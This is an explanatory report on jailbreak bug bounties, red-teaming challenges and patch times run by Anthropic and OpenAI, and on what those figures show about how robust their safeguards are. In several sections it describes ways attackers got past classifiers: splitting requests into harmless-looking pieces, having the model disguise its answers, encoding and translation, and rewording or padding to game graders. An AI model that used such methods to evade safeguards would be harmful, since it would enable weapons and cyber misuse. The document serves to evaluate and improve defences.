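# Jailbreak bug bounties and time to patch as evidence about how robust AI safeguards are

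## What jailbreak bounties and patch times are meant to show

Companies that offer large language models to the public add safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with prohibited harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a bank. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some developers run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to find and report jailbreaks. When a report comes in, the developer issues a patch, which is a change to the safeguards that stops the technique from working.

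Developers then cite the results as evidence that their safeguards hold. In a statement on access to Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic said that testers from government, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, lists among its six main points that the company reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as reports arrive.

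Suppose a developer announces that over the past year it paid bounties for only two jailbreaks and fixed each within two days. Someone deciding whether the model should stay on sale mostly wants to know about the jailbreaks that nobody reported. The two figures are only indirect evidence about those, and the strength of that evidence depends on facts that the developer may not publish and often doesn't know.

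### How a guarded model works

Safeguards start with refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline prohibited requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems that block harmful prompts or outputs. An input classifier checks a request before the model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer, usually together with the request, and can cut it off partway. Monitoring is slower. Automated systems and staff review past conversations for patterns that don't show up in any single exchange, and the developer can suspend the accounts responsible. Some developers also verify customers' identities before giving them access to the most sensitive capabilities.

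In GPT-5.6, for example, a fast classifier first sorts conversations by topic. Anything related to biological and chemical weapons or to cybersecurity goes to a slower model, which places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. The two larger models in the family have an extra classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it writes) and can pause the answer while a separate check runs. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the combined monitors caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to catch some of what the monitors miss.

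Classifiers are trained on examples rather than programmed with hand-written rules. For the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic listed allowed and disallowed kinds of content and had a language model generate many prompts and answers of each kind. It then added translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited output, fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the compute needed to run the system rose by about a quarter.

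Such a classifier in effect draws a boundary between texts it allows and texts it blocks, and the developer chooses where that boundary lies. A stricter boundary misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones (false positives). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately places the boundary so that the classifiers also block requests that are probably benign. It calls this strip of blocked but mostly harmless requests a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. This matters when counting jailbreaks, because some successful ones fall within the margin and get past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous.

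### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks answers across a whole class of prohibited requests. Most bounty money goes to universal jailbreaks because serious harm usually takes many steps. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of turns with the model to get real help with a cyberattack, and that the effort grows exponentially if every turn needs a new jailbreak.

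Suppose a task takes 20 turns, and a narrow technique, reworked each time, has an 80% chance of succeeding on each turn. The chance of completing all 20 without a block is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. With a universal technique that has a 99% chance on each turn, it is about 82%. An attacker can retry blocked turns, so the narrow technique may still complete the task, but retrying takes hours and increases the risk that monitoring will pick out the account.

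The argument is weaker when a single answer is dangerous by itself. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by letting graders raise the score of a narrow or unreliable technique if it produced, for example, a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". In Anthropic's February 2025 contest, a universal jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all eight prohibited questions. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, calls a technique universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A technique that worked on seven of eight questions would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak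 means little without the definition they used.

### Bounties, challenges and patches

A bounty programme is a standing or time-limited offer of money for jailbreaks that meet stated terms. The terms set which harms count, how universal the technique must be, who may take part and what participants may disclose afterwards. For example, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on biological threats. OpenAI's open Safety Bug Bounty, by contrast, excludes jailbreaks, as Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports, and the company takes them through separate private programmes. A low payout count in the open programme would therefore provide no evidence about jailbreaks.

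A public challenge is a short contest, open to anyone, to break a demonstration version of a safeguard. Unlike a bounty on a live product, it can keep the target fixed, which affects how to interpret the result. In its 2025 contest, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged, so everyone attacked the same target and late entrants could build on the experience of earlier ones. A live product changes while people are attacking it, and the developer may patch a weakness before an attacker has worked out how to exploit it fully.

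The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have likened jailbreak bounties to the disclosure schemes that help keep ordinary software secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The comparison fits the reporting of flaws much better than their repair. When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace it to particular lines of code and rewrite them, though the fix is sometimes incomplete. A jailbreak has no faulty line to rewrite, so the developer adds examples of the attack to the training data of a classifier or of the model and trains it again, which shifts the boundary between what is blocked and what is allowed.

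The effect of a patch is measured as a rate. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the fix makes the model less convenient for ordinary users.

A patch may also miss attacks similar to the one it was designed to stop. Before GPT-5.6 launched, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and patching, and in every round the institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Developers of hosted models do have an advantage over software vendors,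 because a patch on their own servers reaches every user at once without anyone having to install it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticizes how developers handle reports but accepts that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak.

### Safety cases and indicators

Payouts and patches can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose safeguards include a jailbreak bounty and a patch to the models every 24 hours. It makes assumptions about the time after release, for instance that the developer can bring risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit. Such assumptions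 can stop being true as more people attack the model. An indicator is a quantity that the developer tracks after deployment to check whether an assumption of the safety case still holds. The number of payouts and the time to patch are natural candidates, but how useful they are depends on which assumption they are supposed to check.

### Three claims from the same figures

Developers and their readers use these figures to support three claims:

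- Attacks are hard to find.
- The developer closes known attacks quickly.
- Few unknown attacks are in use.

The difficulty of finding an attack is the time or money that a person of a given skill must spend to get one working jailbreak. The number of payouts is evidence of that difficulty only when combined with the hours participants put in, and even then only for those attackers and their methods. FAR.AI searched with publicly documented techniques, found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. The UK institute, as described above, had needed only hours. Its testers worked before launch, on versions that OpenAI then patched, and they could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which ordinary attackers can't. Both results can be right, but neither measures the difficulty for a patient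 criminal group with its own methods.

Claims about speed of repair cover only the attacks that the developer knows about. They are the easiest of these claims to document because the developer holds the records, but a shipped fix may not work. The Decoder reported that OpenAI pushed several updates after the UK institute broke an earlier model, GPT-5.5, with a universal jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. Retesting helps show whether fixes still work. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, OpenAI describes regression tests that check whether jailbreaks from earlier testing periods have started working again.

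The claim that few unknown attacks are in use is about people outside the bounty programme. An undisclosed attack is a working jailbreak that its finder has neither reported to the developer nor made public, so it produces no payout and no patch time. There is reason to think such attacks exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. People with those aims gain nothing by reporting what they find. Well-meaning finders may have nowhere to send a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no disclosure channel.

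An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A skilled person needs 400 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak for a certain model. Participants in the bounty programme spend 800 hours searching in a year, find two, and report both. The developer patches each in two days. Meanwhile, a hundred people outside the programme spend 40 hours each, or 4,000 hours in total. Each has only about a one in ten chance of success, but together they find ten jailbreaks on average, and they report none. Two of the ten are similar enough to the reported ones that the patches stop them too, but the other eight still work at the end of the year.

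Attacks on this model are hard to find, and the developer closes known attacks quickly. It is false that few unknown attacks are in use. Now change only the number of outsiders, from a hundred to ten, and suppose that the patches happen to miss what they find:

| | A hundred outsiders | Ten outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per jailbreak, on average | 400 | 400 |
| Hours inside the programme | 800 | 800 |
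| Payouts | 2 | 2 |
| Days to patch each | 2 | 2 |
| Hours outside the programme | 4,000 | 400 |
| Unreported finds, on average | 10 | 1 |
| Unreported jailbreaks still working at year's end | 8 | 1 |

The developer's published figures are identical in both columns. The columns differ in the amount of effort outside the programme and the share of finders who report, and neither a payout count nor a patch time measures either of these. The number of jailbreaks also doesn't show how many people use them. A finder can pass a technique on, so eight jailbreaks may have eight users or eight thousand.

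A bounty can also miss misuse when a safeguard isn't running on every route to the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody there needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attack a copy of the model with the live classifiers attached, so even months of highly skilled attacks on that copy would not have revealed the gap.

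## The bounty programmes and public challenges so far

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have each run several bounty rounds for universal jailbreaks, mostly on biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic published detailed results for its first two rounds, one of which produced a universal jailbreak. For most later rounds, the companies' announcements include the terms but no results. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the developer's announcement.

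| Round | Dates | Model | Who could enter | Hours | Full success | Top reward | Paid out | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype | Two months, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 405 invited applicants | About 4,720 | All ten questions, at half the detail of an unguarded model | $15,000 | $95,000 | Paper with results |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 3–10 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anyone | About 3,700 | All eight questions with one technique | $20,000 | $55,000 | Post with results |
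| Anthropic, May 2025 | To 18 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Invited applicants | – | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 | – | Terms |
| Anthropic, standing programme | Open-ended (terms of March 2026) | Its latest model | Accepted applicants | – | Detailed answers across a set of biological questions | $35,000 | – | Terms |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Outside testers | Over 1,000 | Use of the model as if it had no safeguards | – | – | Hours and outcome |
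| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Invited and accepted applicants | – | All ten questions with one prompt | $25,000 | – | Terms |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | GPT-5 | Invited and accepted applicants | – | All ten questions with one prompt, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | – | Terms |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 28 April–27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Invited and accepted applicants | – | All five questions with one prompt, without setting off moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 | – | Terms |
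| OpenAI, standing programme | From 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards | Accepted applicants | – | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 | – | Terms |

### The 2024 prototype test

In August 2024, Anthropic asked for volunteers to attack a safeguard that it had not yet released. It already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models with HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, defined as one that could draw answers to a set number of harmful questions.

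Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing them for experience, available time and ethical judgment. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. It explained the system's design to participants. For most of the programme, they could submit a set of answers, learn which ones had passed, and try once more.

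To decide whether an answer was detailed enough to count, Anthropic put each question to models without refusal training and turned their answers into a list of key facts. A grading model then checked how many of those facts appeared in a participant's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half of the average score of the models without refusal training on that question. The reward rose with the number of questions passed.

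None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant passed on six across all of their reports combined. No report counted as a universal jailbreak, partly because the definition was strict. Under FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters, eight of the ten questions would have been enough, so some of those nine reports might have qualified.

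Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, including just under $3,000 for surveys about working hours. Participants earned more than $90,000 for jailbreak reports, although the programme found no universal jailbreak. The total payout is therefore a poor measure of how many universal jailbreaks were found.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. Anthropic traced it to an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count the report. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifier, but on a live product an attacker would still have obtained the text. Anthropic concluded that testers should attack the surrounding infrastructure as well as the classifiers.

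Anthropic estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person had used the system, and calibrating the totals against the hours participants reported in the surveys. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is therefore the low end of the range, although Anthropic warns that the self-reports may have inflated the whole estimate.

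Many of the strongest reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers. Participants reworded questions until they looked harmless, or got the model to write so much that the answer picked up points along the way. Anthropic believes that many of these answers gave much less dangerous help than their scores suggest. But participants had little reason to go further, because an answer passed with half the detail and a complete one earned nothing extra. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would have needed the complete answer, and Anthropic accepts that better incentives might have brought out stronger attacks.

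Anthropic used the best participant's result to estimate how much the safeguards would hinder a real project. It assumed that an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is then 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. Anthropic suggests that the safeguards could reduce the model's help by several orders of magnitude for processes with many steps, but calls the calculation illustrative. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, which does not fit the test results, since only four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 passed on the easiest. An attacker who needed help mainly with steps like the easy ones would do far better than the calculation implies.

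Anthropic also ran a random tenth of the programme's queries against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards. Anthropic's explanation is that participants had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even a model that didn't refuse often failed to give the answer they wanted.

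### From the prototype to a usable classifier

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too much for a commercial release. Anthropic had tuned it for robustness and accepted the false positives. The company then trained revised classifiers on many more examples of harmless content and more varied attacks, set new thresholds, and used a smaller model to reduce computing costs.

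One revised system used the same rules about prohibited content as the prototype. It had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic and stopped more of the recorded attacks than the prototype had. But the participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype and never had the chance to adapt them to the revised system.

Another revised system covered only chemical weapons. It reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The system that people attacked for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic disclosed this in its announcement, but readers can easily attribute both results to the same system when they are quoted together.

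Anthropic made the automated attacks for the chemical system by combining known jailbreak techniques, new ones from its own staff, and transformations such as translation and encoding. It set aside for testing 5,681 attempts that used only techniques absent from the augmented training data, so the result reflects more than memorised examples. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including at least two harmful ones. This standard was easier to meet than the one in the human test, but no single transformation worked on all ten questions. However, a fixed list of attacks can't be adapted after a refusal, as a person's attempts can. Anthropic also chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, which may make the 4.4% look slightly better than it should.

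### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one prohibited question. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

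Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its progress chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out anyone who tried that level but never passed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova won the $20,000 prize with a technique that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic called another entrant's technique borderline, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question as input and had to be changed substantially for some of the other questions. The remaining two each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One of them won the $10,000 prize for being first. Anthropic then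 paid a further $25,000 to the two entrants who had not won an advertised prize, bringing the total to $55,000.

The 2024 test had produced no universal jailbreak, although its participants spent more hours on it by Anthropic's estimate. Several differences could account for this. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and they could keep trying, whereas those in 2024 had one retry. The public challenge also had eight questions on one type of weapon, instead of ten across four. Its classifiers may have been closer to the revised system, which covered chemical weapons too and blocked far less. Anthropic did not vary these conditions one at a time, so the two results don't show how much each mattered.

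Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack because participants had a grader, while a criminal can check a set of instructions only by following them, which is slow and difficult. The defences also stayed fixed during the challenge. On a live product, Anthropic could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers. Both points are reasonable, but a criminal can also spend much longer than a week on the problem.

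The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Participants could usually run the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. Because only four entrants got through, even one grading mistake at that stage would have changed the result noticeably.

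In a later post, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers had led to one universal jailbreak. This appears to be the one that Ismailov and Asanova found, which came from the open contest rather than from the invited participants of 2024.

### Anthropic's programmes since the challenge

In May 2025, Anthropic returned to invited participants and offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of the classifiers, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The company wanted to test protections that it expected to need for more capable models under its safety policy. The round closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic announced that participants would move to a new programme on Claude Opus 4, but it gave no results for the earlier round. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and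 forums, if the jailbreaks concerned biological threats.

In the standing programme, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, accepted participants receive biological questions, and the reward depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not describe a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic fixes it. Outsiders therefore depend on Anthropic to publish the number of jailbreaks the programme has found.

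Anthropic published figures for human attacks on its next generation of classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers++. Further testing of the original system had shown that attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. The original classifiers checked prompts and answers separately and could miss the connection between them. Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that checks both together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. To reduce this, it added a lightweight first check that uses the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The final system adds about 1% to computation, and in a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

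Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 test in one respect, because they attacked a system that a company could afford to run and customers could tolerate.

Anthropic also expresses the result, one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. That rate depends on how people attack as well as on the safeguards. If testers doubled the number of queries by sending near-identical prompts and found nothing new, the rate would halve, but the system would be no safer.

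Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics, certain techniques reduced a model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may receive poor advice. But the loss varied between techniques, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers could develop new ones that weaken the model less.

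Anthropic ran another external bounty before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch post reported no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. SecurityWeek repeated the figure but did not independently confirm it. Anthropic presented the result as evidence about the model's cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) likewise covers the bounty in its chapter on cyber risks. The result therefore doesn't support claims about the model's safeguards against biological weapons.

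The launch post also reported other outside tests of the same cyber safeguards. One external partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Outside red-teaming organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long tasks, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. That progress makes the bounty result less reassuring, since it suggests that a skilled team with more time might have succeeded. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

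People outside Anthropic's programme soon claimed successes too. 0DIN, a separate bounty programme for generative AI, said it already had eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 when another researcher's jailbreak made headlines. 0DIN has an interest in advertising a large number, and if the eleven were narrow, they would be consistent with Anthropic's report that its bounty had found no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic disputed a jailbreak that a researcher claimed shortly after the launch. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Outsiders can't settle such disputes without seeing the prompts and answers and agreeing on how to grade them.

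### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI opened one of its private jailbreak rounds on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use software tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that answered all ten of its biological and chemical questions from a clean chat. The first team to do so with several prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and any findings.

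The GPT-5 round began two months later with the same number of questions and the same rewards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. A prompt that obtained all ten answers but triggered moderation would no longer win, so a lack of winners in this round would be weaker evidence that nobody could get the answers.

From May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, OpenAI met roughly weekly with the UK AI Security Institute, which attacked prototype safeguards, waited for OpenAI to strengthen them, and attacked again. Experts had therefore probably removed some of the easier weaknesses before bounty participants started.

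In April 2026, OpenAI reduced the challenge to five questions for GPT-5.5 and limited it to Codex Desktop, its coding application. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward for a single prompt but listed no fixed prize for using several. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

The smaller number of questions makes a win easier, other things being equal. A technique with a 90% chance on each question, independent of the others, would clear ten questions about 35% of the time and five about 59% of the time. Even if OpenAI published the number of winners in each round, a rise between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would not by itself show that the safeguards had weakened.

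On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 round into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The new amount applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until testing of the older model ended on 27 July. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the original reward. The increase does not show this either, since a company might double a reward because nobody had claimed it or because a successful report had proved to be worth more than the reward. The announcements of all four rounds also omit the number of participants and the hours they spent, so even if nobody had ever won, the reason could be strong safeguards or very few serious attempts.

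### Outside testing of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that internal and external tests had found the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes dedicated jailbreak testing by four private red-teaming organisations, some of which had worked on earlier models and knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards well.

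These testers had better access than ordinary customers because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. When they submitted a jailbreak, OpenAI first checked whether it obtained behaviour that company policy prohibits. If it did, OpenAI measured how much the technique reduced the model's capability. For cybersecurity jailbreaks, it did this by testing how well the model could write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria, though they may have found techniques that obtained little prohibited behaviour or made the model much less capable. OpenAI does not report how many hours they worked, so the result is hard to compare with Anthropic's tests.

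OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and the company added mitigations against them. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outside users can't see. One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the tested model alone. The outside organisations may have missed these jailbreaks, or they may have been testing a version in which OpenAI had already fixed them. Either way, "no qualifying jailbreak found" describes what four organisations achieved with the access and time they had. OpenAI says any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks.

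OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons like this can favour the newer model. For a similar test in the system card, OpenAI had attacking models write prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, so it expected the earlier models to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps rule out the possibility that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but the prompts were still aimed at its predecessors.

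SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, used its own set of questions to test which biological requests models refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, so some of the improvement may have come from Astra refusing more readily in general.

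## Choosing the terms of a bounty

The main official advice on jailbreak bounties is *From bugs to bypasses*, written by the AI Security Institute with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the two bodies drew on the NCSC's existing toolkit for software flaws, the institute's evaluations of safeguards, and its experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They advise developers to set up mature processes for managing security and handling reports before inviting jailbreak reports, because developers without them may mishandle what they receive.

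According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two bodies also ask for a clearly defined scope, an internal review that deals with known weaknesses before launch, and reports that staff can track and reproduce. They warn that sorting through reports can be expensive and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave several questions to further research, including what incentives to offer, how to judge severity, and how open a programme should be. An organiser must therefore set most of the terms without an official answer, and each choice affects how the result should be interpreted.

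### What counts as success

The terms must say how many questions a participant has to get answered and how many tries they have. Take again a technique with a 90% chance on each question, independently of the others. Its chance of winning depends heavily on the rules:

| Rule for a ten-question challenge | Chance that the technique wins |
|---|---|
| All ten questions, one try each | 35% |
| At least eight of the ten, one try each | 93% |
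| All ten, with one retry of each failed question | 90% |

The safeguards are equally weak in all three cases. A strict rule saves the developer from paying for techniques that fail on some questions, but if nobody wins under it, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the best failed attempt may have answered nine questions out of ten.

If a jailbreak gets answers to nine of ten questions, whether those answers would help an attacker depends on which one is missing. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that someone would need answered to cause the harm. Participants who know every question in advance can tailor a technique that may fail on the rest of the subject, so an organiser can also hold some questions back and test each winning prompt on them.

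The organiser also has to choose whether a single prompt must achieve the whole jailbreak. A single prompt is easy for staff to check, and it is dangerous because anyone can copy it without understanding it. But attackers can combine several techniques, so Anthropic also added up what each participant in its 2024 test had achieved across all their reports. A programme that pays only for single prompts gives people no reason to report a working combination, so its results provide little evidence about that kind of attack. A smaller prize for using several prompts, like the one OpenAI offered for ChatGPT agent, brings in some of those reports.

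The required level of detail is harder to set. A low bar, such as the half-detail rule in Anthropic's 2024 test, reveals partial successes that the developer would want to know about. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, a low bar also makes that result more convincing, because participants had less to achieve. But that test showed that participants can pass by rewording questions or producing very long answers, without getting much dangerous help. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that keep the request openly harmful and work on models without classifiers. Anthropic concluded that attackers tend to target the weakest part of a system, which here seemed to be the grading.

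Scores under such a rule can overstate the help that some participants obtained and understate the help that others could have obtained if they had a reason to continue. These errors affect different reports, so they don't reliably cancel out.

Several changes would reduce the problem. Anthropic's standing programme now pays on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy, so participants have a reason to continue past the halfway mark. For its later automated tests, the company added a check that the output answered the original harmful question, which makes rewording the question less useful. An organiser could also cap the length of a graded answer. Limiting feedback helps too, because participants who can't see their scores, as in 2024, can't easily adjust an answer to score higher.

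An automatic grader is fast and applies the same procedure to everyone, but Anthropic found that its grader had trouble telling harmless background knowledge from information that someone could act on. Experts are better placed to judge that, but they are slower and more expensive, and using them means showing dangerous material to more people.

The developer's own staff usually have the final say on how a report is graded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers use rubrics that participants can't see, and have an incentive to understate severity because a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a report qualifies. They also propose appeals to an independent expert, whom the developer could overrule only with senior managers' approval. *AI safety bounties*, a report from the research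 organisation Rethink Priorities, includes a similar model in which participants must convince a panel of experts that an issue deserves resources.

A company can reasonably keep part of the rubric private, since a list of the facts that a good answer contains could help someone build a weapon or help a participant fool the grader. That doesn't justify hiding the pass mark or the general criteria. Grades from different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic has acknowledged that the field has no agreed way of describing a jailbreak's severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a shared rating system.

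Rules about reliability and repair can also exclude serious attacks. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts hidden instructions that hijack another person's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. If an organiser applied the same rule to jailbreaks, it would exclude one that works 30% of the time, even though someone who tried it ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

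The same programme requires each flaw to have a clear set of steps that would fix it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. This keeps out vague complaints, and OpenAI says it can't pay for suggestions of general product improvements. But a programme that accepts only flaws with a known fix will fix nearly all the flaws it accepts, so a high repair rate would partly reflect the entry rules.

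### Which system to test

A bounty on a prototype lets the developer fix weaknesses before anyone depends on the safeguard. The result applies to the released product only if the two are similar, and developers often loosen a prototype before release because it blocks too many harmless requests. A prototype bounty is therefore most useful for finding problems, and evidence about the released product requires a second test on the final version.

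A demonstration version can stay fixed for the length of a contest, which makes the hours participants spend on it easier to interpret. If participants spend 1,000 hours on a live product and the developer changes the safeguards ten times at regular intervals, each version gets only about 100 hours of testing. However, testing a fixed version doesn't show how well the developer responds when someone finds a weakness.

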